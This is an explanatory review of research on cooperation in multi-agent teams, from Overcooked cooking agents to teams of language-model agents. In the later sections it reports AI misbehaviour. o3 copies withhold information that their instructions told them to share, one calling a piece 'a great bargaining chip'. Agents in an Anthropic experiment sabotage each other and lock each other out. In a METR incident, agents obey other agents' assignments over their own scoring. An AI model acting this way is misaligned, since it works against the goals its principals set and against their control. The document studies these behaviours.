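Two-player teams with some individuality learned to pass. In one recording, a player dribbled into a corner and passed the ball across to a teammate who had run to the goal, and the teammate scored. Identical players often chased the ball together. In teams of five, one player became a goalkeeper, although all five had the same body.

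Teams did best when their players differed moderately. In the version without kicking, two-player teams did better with a target difference of 0.2 than with 0.1 or 0.5. In the harder five-player game with kicking, a team with no limit on how different its players could become failed to learn the task. Bettini and colleagues think such teams failed to share useful skills like dribbling. A good team seems to need players who share many skills but use some of them differently, so their roles can still be quite broad.

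A pass supplies a partner, as the hand-overs in Counter Circuit do. These experiments suggest that agents that differ are more likely to make use of each other, at least when chasing the ball together works badly. They give no evidence that the goalkeeper would leave its goal to take over from a defender who had stopped moving.

### Training with awkward partners

An agent meant to work with strangers needs practice with partners that behave in different ways. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, argue that the partners should also be specialists. They tested this in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, where a specialist nearly always completes the same recipe.

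They measure a population of training partners by the recipes it completes. Its *diversity* is the entropy of recipes across the whole population, and its *specialisation* is the average entropy within each pair of cooks, with a minus sign. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* bases both measures on mutual information, the amount that knowing the pair tells you about the recipe:

mutual information = diversity + specialisation

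Suppose there are four pairs and four recipes. If each pair always makes the same recipe and no two pairs share one, the population's diversity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits and its specialisation is 0, the highest possible value, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If each pair instead makes all four recipes equally often, the pairs no longer have distinct preferences. The diversity is still 2 bits, but the specialisation is −2 and the mutual information is 0.

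Training with specialised partners probably helps because unspecialised partners go along with whatever the trainee does. A trainee that always starts onion soup can succeed with all of them without learning to notice what its partner is doing. That habit fails with a partner that will only make tomato soup, so the trainee has to pay attention.

Specialists can also cooperate too poorly to be useful training partners. One existing method produces diverse partners by training them to do badly with each other, but many of them cannot cooperate with any sensible partner they haven't trained with. Charakorn and colleagues call this *overfitness* and measure it by how often a population fails with an ideal generalist. To reduce it, they train a new partner to earn reward alongside each overfit one, so that it learns the original's preferences without its worst habits. Agents trained with the new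 populations were more robust than those trained with the originals.

*PopGen* (2026) likewise warns that incoherent partners can teach an agent habits that are useless or harmful with realistic partners. In its experiments, every training pool had eight members, and increasing the number of distinct agents among them from three to four raised performance with new partners by 34%.

If anything, these results support using a broad agent that has practised with narrow partners, rather than a team of specialists. Charakorn and colleagues train a generalist with partners that each specialise in a recipe, which is different from performing only one role within it.

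### Finding out what a partner can do

A newcomer may also be unable to do certain jobs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent with partners whose capabilities are limited and hidden, so it has to explore what each one can do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) has the agent build an explicit model of its current partner's capabilities that it can reuse in other tasks.

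A small calculation illustrates why this knowledge matters. Suppose that the server leaves the kitchen, and its replacement is equally likely to be a server or a cook that can only handle onions. An onion specialist left behind gets a useful partner half the time. A generalist can take whichever role the newcomer lacks, provided that it works out which one that is. If it is right with probability a, and its breadth reduces output by a fraction d, the generalist does better on average when

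(1 − d)a > 0.5

If breadth reduces output by 5%, the generalist needs to be right only about 53% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Breadth is therefore very valuable when a team's membership is uncertain, as long as the agent adapts to its partner. Results from Counter Circuit suggest that this condition is hard to meet. Agents trained with a population of partners still left the onions untouched, even though the onions were in plain view and were the other cook's only contribution.

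Their training may have taught them to ignore partners. FCP's population includes agents from early stages of training, which presumably leave tasks in the kitchen half finished. A trainee that has met many such partners could learn to do everything itself. It would then be good at covering for a weak partner but poor at accepting help from a capable one. Biswas and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a study could test it by varying the share of weak partners in training.

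### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on arbitrary layouts. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained agents in a constantly changing set of environments using only self-play, where each agent cooperates with a copy of itself rather than a population of partners.

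Jha and colleagues first used a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, one pair may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue one goes down, while another learns the opposite. When agents from the two pairs play together, they go to the same square. FCP agents learn to react to either habit, but they fail when the squares move. Agents that had trained with random positions did well with new partners whether the squares moved or not, even on a fixed layout they had not trained on.

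The agents earned 0.931 of the highest conceivable reward on that layout, which is 200 points. An ideal agent would earn 191 points, or 0.955, because it loses 1 point on each of the three steps it needs to reach its square and then gains a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97. The trained agents were therefore only about 2.5% short of the ideal, although they had never seen the layout or the partner before.

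Jha and colleagues built a program that can generate about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. When paired with people, agents trained on these kitchens scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and people rated them as better teammates than all the alternatives. An agent that cooks in thousands of kitchens probably has to change jobs often, because it will sometimes start near the onions and sometimes near the serving area. That would broaden its role as well as its experience of kitchens, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made it a better partner.

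Training agents in varied environments doesn't always prepare them for new partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. If both agents learn to meet at the goal further left, that habit works wherever the goals are, so varying their positions doesn't discourage it. The habit fails only when a partner has a different preference, such as meeting at the higher goal.

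Zhang and colleagues therefore vary both the environments and the partners. They train a population of agents by self-play across many environments and save copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all of these copies in the same range of environments. It also has to predict what the environment will look like after its next action, which is difficult without anticipating what its partner will do. When the goals and the partner were both new, agents whose training varied only the environments earned about half as much as agents trained this way.

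In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens, including Counter Circuit. Agents trained with the combined method scored significantly higher with people than any of the others did, including several that had trained directly in those kitchens. People also rated these agents as more adaptable and less frustrating. Removing the prediction task reduced their performance with unfamiliar agents, which suggests that they succeed partly because they anticipate their partners.

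None of these results directly measures help. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Biswas and colleagues found only a weak relation between reward and hand-overs, so the new agents may have scored well there by cooking efficiently and keeping out of the way. The ratings make this less likely, because a cook that ignores its partner would probably not seem adaptable, but counting the hand-overs in the recorded games would give better evidence.

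### A narrow gap and a missing partner

Bettini and colleagues also tested whether a varied team can recover from the same problem twice. Two linked agents of different sizes had to pass through two gaps to reach a goal. At first, both gaps were wide enough for either agent. After 100 rounds of training, one gap became too narrow for the larger agent, and the success rate fell to about half, both for agents with identical policies and for agents whose policies could differ.

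The agents that could differ gradually learned to send the larger one through the larger gap, but the identical agents never did. Both teams recovered when the gap widened again at round 700. When it narrowed a second time, at round 900, the varied team's performance did not drop, while the identical agents failed as often as they had the first time.

Bettini and colleagues call the skill that the varied team retained "latent". A skill that lasts without use would help with rescues, since an agent trained for several roles might otherwise forget the ones it rarely uses. But the agents' policies remained very different while both gaps were wide, so they may have kept using separate gaps and practising the skill the whole time.

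The identical agents were also at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had no labels to tell them apart. In another of the paper's tasks, where four agents had to explore separate corridors, labels helped identical agents learn different behaviour, though the labelled agents still did worse than agents with a controlled amount of difference. Labels might also have helped the identical agents with the gaps.

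The narrowing gap required two agents to behave differently, and a varied team could do that without either agent knowing the other's job. When a partner stops working, however, another agent has to take over its job and so needs to know how to do it. Varied teams are therefore better prepared for changes that require a new division of labour, and broad agents are better prepared for the loss of a partner.

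None of these experiments varies role breadth alone and then measures help. Panny and colleagues come closest, but their agents don't learn. Overcooked would allow a fairly simple test. Pairs of cooks would train in a one-pot kitchen for the same shared reward and the same number of steps. Half the pairs would keep their roles throughout, and the other half would swap roles after every game. The experimenter would then stop one cook with a finished soup in the pot and see whether the other served it. The experimenter should also test whether each cook can make and serve a soup when it works alone from the start of a game. If a cook can do this but leaves its stopped partner's soup in the pot, it has learned how to do the job but not when to take it over.

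## What teams of language-model agents show

Unlike a cook trained only on onions, a language model can attempt almost any job described to it in words, so teams of language-model agents are a good test of the ability view. If ability is the main limit on help, copies of a capable model should help each other readily, at least when somebody tells them to and they lose nothing by helping.

### Free information

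Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company had 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent began with a share of them. Every agent always had two tasks to complete, and each task required four pieces chosen at random. A public directory listed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times.

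Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. The agent that submitted a finished task earned $10,000, while the agents that had supplied the pieces earned nothing. An agent could send a false value without penalty, because only the agent that used it lost money. Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

The agents had equal abilities but different holdings, so they could help each other only by supplying pieces. In the payoff model, c and d would both be zero, and sending a piece would be worthwhile for any agent that put a positive weight on its partner's revenue. Their instructions corresponded to a weight of 1.

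As a baseline, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it can. It needs one round to gather the pieces for a task and another to submit it, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. In practice, it averaged 204. The table gives each model's results as a percentage of this "perfect play" in the normal game and in two variations.

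| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

A very capable model can be a poor teammate. OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini, but its teams finished only a third as many tasks. Across all eight models, the correlation between performance in the game and a common measure of general capability was 0.16. Eight models are too few to show that capability and cooperation are unrelated, since the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

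### Unwilling or unable

A team can score badly because its members won't share information, or because they ask for the wrong pieces and forget to submit finished work. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one setup, the system requested every missing piece from the agents that had it in each round, and those agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to request the right pieces and submit their tasks.

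When replies were automated, o3 reached 94.9% of perfect play, so it could ask and submit well. When requests were automated, it reached only 15.2%, which suggests that its problem was sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily when asked but was bad at asking.

A team can lose most of its output even when its members answer most requests. When requests were automated, o3 answered about 62% of them. If each of the four requests for a task has a 62% chance of success, all four succeed only about 15% of the time (0.62⁴). Agents could receive the missing pieces in later rounds, so this is only a rough estimate of the share of tasks they would finish.

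Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly failed to cooperate. This is less convincing for the two smaller models, which did much worse when requests were automated than in the normal game. If they were only unwilling to cooperate, asking them for more information should not have made them finish fewer tasks. The share of tasks they submitted once they had every piece also fell, from about 95% to 61% for o3-mini and to 71% for GPT-5-mini. When replies were automated, both submitted nearly every task they could, so handling so many requests may have distracted them from their own work.

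The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, bargaining or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one case, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". A search for words like "leverage" will also pick up some innocent sentences, and a model's written thoughts may not determine its actions. Still, the evidence of unwillingness to help is fairly strong for o3 and weak for o3-mini.

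A selfish agent would have some reason to bargain in this game. Each piece had only one holder at the start, so an agent could hope to get something by refusing to send a piece until its partner sent one back. A sole supplier of onions has the same temptation. But these agents were instructed to maximise everyone's revenue, and withholding pieces only delayed that.

### Clear instructions and small bonuses

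Yadav and colleagues then tried three ways of improving the teams.

One intervention told agents the best strategy, which was to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83% and DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. Yadav and colleagues see this as a remedy for agents that don't know what to do. But the instructions also tell agents to share, so they could work on unwilling agents too. GPT-5-mini, one of the models the researchers classed as unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from being paid.

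The payment was $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value. With this bonus, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. The result favours the reward view, because the agents' roles and abilities stayed the same.

However, o3 still reached only 49% of perfect play and left almost a third of requests unanswered, even though each answer would have earned it money. Unlike a reward in training, this kind of bonus is a sentence in the agent's instructions and doesn't change the model, so it works only if the model already tends to pursue money mentioned in its instructions.

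The last change hid other agents' revenue, the system's public messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. GPT-5-mini improved by 49% and o3-mini by 29%, while Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing other agents' revenue made some models competitive, while Claude Sonnet 4 used the same information to coordinate. Because the change removed several things at once, a shorter, less distracting prompt could also explain some of the gains.

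Adding potential helpers to a team did not always lead to more help. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the team size to 20 agents, DeepSeek-R1's teams finished no more tasks than they had with ten.

### When each agent knows something different

These eight models all date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at sharing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of the company's own more recent Claude models. Groups of four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one.

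Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better on this test, whereas Yadav and colleagues found no clear relation with capability. But the tests make different demands. An agent in the simulated company has to respond to a request for a specific piece of information, while in a group discussion it has to realise that what it knows matters, and the others have to believe it. So the wrong choices may reflect poor judgement more than unwillingness to help.

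### Giving language models roles

Designers often divide a team of language models into roles such as programmer and tester by writing a different prompt for each role. Unlike the separate training in *Divide and Cooperate*, prompting leaves an agent's abilities unchanged, so an agent with a tester's prompt could still write the program. In principle, such a team could combine the efficiency of specialists with the flexibility of generalists.

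*SwarmSys* (2025) compares teams with and without roles on exam questions, using randomly organised teams as a baseline. With four agents, teams with roles answered 56.3% correctly and teams without them 43.2%. The gap was about the same with 32 agents. Teams using the paper's method, in which agents adjust their division of labour as they work, scored 74.3% with four agents. Roles therefore seem to help, though letting agents adapt them may help more. The method also has agents check answers through debate, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

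Whether to use a team at all depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with about the same computing budget. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In the other three, they worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or did some of both.

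On a financial analysis test, the single agent scored 34.9% and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. On a planning test in which agents craft objects in the video game *Minecraft*, the single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. The lowest team score was 70% below the single agent's.

The financial agents could investigate different sources at the same time. Kim and colleagues describe teams in the crafting task that assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to craft the object. The first two jobs were unnecessary because looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the supplies.

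A second cook adds labor to a kitchen, but the teams of language-model agents in this experiment had to divide a fixed amount of computing between their members and use some of it for messages. A team could therefore do better than one generalist only if the benefits of working together outweighed the computing used for coordination. Teams usually did worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent could already complete more than 45% of the time.

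Kim and colleagues varied how agents communicated rather than whether they had specialised roles, so their results are mostly about when to divide the work. Anthropic did vary the roles, in groups of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. It told some groups only to form teams. For others, it specified the types of team, such as programmers, artists and play testers, or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

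The prompts made little difference, but the test could hardly have detected a difference because all the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and nobody could understand their controls.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much the agents worked on each other's parts of the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wrote code for the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned many of them. The later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes into the finished program.

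Adding code to another agent's file is about the closest thing in these studies to helping with a teammate's work. All the models could do this, but most either rarely did it or caused conflicts when they did. Avoiding a teammate's files can be sensible if each agent has enough work of its own, so the lack of shared editing doesn't prove that any agent needed help and didn't get it.

### When nobody assigns the roles

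Copies of a model that receive the same instructions tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work exactly the same name. Cooks that share a network, with no labels to tell them apart, have a similar problem when they observe the same thing. Language models can avoid duplicating each other's choices by talking to each other or reacting to what others have already done.

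*Drop The Hierarchy And Roles* (2026) found that the second approach can work with very little structure, in an experiment with 25,000 tasks, eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. When the only structure was a fixed order of acting, the agents invented specialised roles and declined tasks outside their competence, and their teams did better than those under central control. Refusing work left agents idle in the simulated kitchen with too many specialists, but the agents in this experiment could choose a role that suited the team before they declined anything.

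SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler introduced in August 2026, has produced roles in much larger populations. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), an online technology glossary entry, describes hundreds of initially identical language-model agents that build lasting objects in a shared environment. They coordinate through *stigmergy*, responding to what others have left behind, as ants do when they follow a scent trail. According to Envisioning's *emergent role differentiation*, the agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without anyone assigning these roles.

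These societies produced a wider and more resilient range of technologies than many agents working in isolation. Envisioning also reports that isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best object. Specialising and building on each other's work therefore seem to have helped more with the range of technologies than with the quality of the best one.

An agent that leaves a useful object behind supplies whoever picks it up, but it may not be trying to help anyone. In Kreider and colleagues' simulation, foragers could likewise feed the nurses just by leaving food in the nest. The roles that appeared in SwarmWorld are good evidence that identical agents can divide their work, but they don't show whether a builder would stop building to help a struggling explorer.

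A division of labour may not make a team more efficient either. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt to find security flaws in open-source software. The agents shared a forum, learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw and built tools for themselves. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for independent agents that used about a quarter as much computing. But about half of the team's discoveries were in parts of the software where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, the team and the independent agents found about the same number of flaws for a given amount of computing.

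### Rewarding the whole team

In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of small language models with different rewards but no assigned roles. The experiments described so far did not change the models' training. In one task, each of four agents received a number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted a list of all four in order. Sorting four numbers is easy, so the agents mainly had to learn to share their numbers with each other.

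Teams succeeded 93% of the time when every agent received the team's reward, but only 13% of the time when agents were rewarded just for their own correct lists. A successful agent's reward was slightly smaller if it had generated more text, so an agent could slightly reduce its own reward by sending a message that helped only its teammates. As training went on, more of the individually rewarded agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing.

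Jha and colleagues gave another set of teams the same amount of experience but trained them to imitate their own successful attempts. These teams succeeded only 35% of the time, so practice and good examples do not explain the success of the shared reward.

The task was harder for larger teams. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching a particular agent, that agent has all the numbers about 86% of the time in a team of four (0.95³), but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen (0.95¹⁵). Agents trained in teams of four still did far better than the alternatives in teams of eight or twelve, but all the methods did poorly in teams of sixteen.

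In a second task, agents explored identical copies of a branching set of rooms, and the team won when any agent found the exit. Every agent saw the doors listed in the same order, so those that could not communicate tended to start with the first door, and they did much worse when the exit was behind the third. Agents that could send messages claimed different branches and reported dead ends, and did about equally well wherever the exit was.

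Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones in this task. Jha and colleagues explain that teammates' reports help each agent to reach the exit and earn its own reward. This explains why agents would read reports, but not why an agent rewarded only for its own success would write them. Unlike the agents in the number task, these agents had started by imitating examples that contained messages. They may have kept writing helpful reports because their rewards gave them little reason to stop.

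These experiments strongly support the reward view. In the number task, the same model with the same abilities learned either to share or to stay silent, depending on whose success earned it a reward. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once.

### Copies that gave up their own scores

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that copies of an OpenAI model had helped one another during an incident the month before, and that some of them had lowered their own scores by doing so. This is surprising if the model had learned only from rewards for its own success.

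Commentators on an online forum have proposed that OpenAI trained the model in groups and rewarded each copy for the group's total score. Suppose five agents each have a hard problem and a 20% chance of solving it alone. On average, the group will solve one. If one agent gives up its own attempt to test an idea for the others, and this doubles the other four's chances to 40%, the group will solve an average of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 problems. Training on the total score would therefore reinforce the sacrifice, which training on individual scores would discourage. The habit could persist in a test that scored each agent separately, because a model tends to repeat what was rewarded in training.

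OpenAI has said that it trains systems in which several agents communicate about the same task, and that it believes some unexpected collaboration during training generalised from this. These statements make the hypothesis more plausible, and Jha and colleagues showed that a shared reward can teach language models to help each other. But the hypothesis remains unconfirmed, because training agents to communicate is not the same as rewarding each of them for the group's total, and Jha and colleagues did not test whether their agents would keep helping once they had separate scores.

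A rival account is that the agents were following instructions they found in their environment. In some systems, one agent coordinates the others by assigning them work, and training may reward all of them for the coordinator's result. An agent trained this way could learn simply to do what other agents ask, without working out whether the group benefits. If another agent then asked it to do something that lowered its own score, it might comply without making a sacrifice in any meaningful sense.

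If group rewards caused the help, agents should be more willing to give up their own scores when they expect the group to gain more, whether or not anyone asks. If the agents were following instructions, their willingness should depend on what other agents tell them to do. METR's findings seem to include both kinds of behaviour, so both explanations could be partly right. Some agents treated assignments from other agents as orders, while others weighed the benefit to the group against the risk to themselves without being told to.

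One commentator cited Anthropic's experiments as an example of how agents behave without training that rewards the group, because its agents cooperated less well. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With some models, the agents usually fought until one locked the others out, or never settled the conflict. In 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, however, the agents eventually agreed on a truce.

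This comparison is weak evidence for the forum hypothesis. Anthropic does not state in its post whether it trained these models with group rewards, and the companies' models differ in many other ways. The three agents also had incompatible goals, so any agent that helped another would have worked against its own instructions. Each could have done the others' jobs, since it could write the program in any of the three languages, but their instructions gave them a reason to stop one another from doing so.
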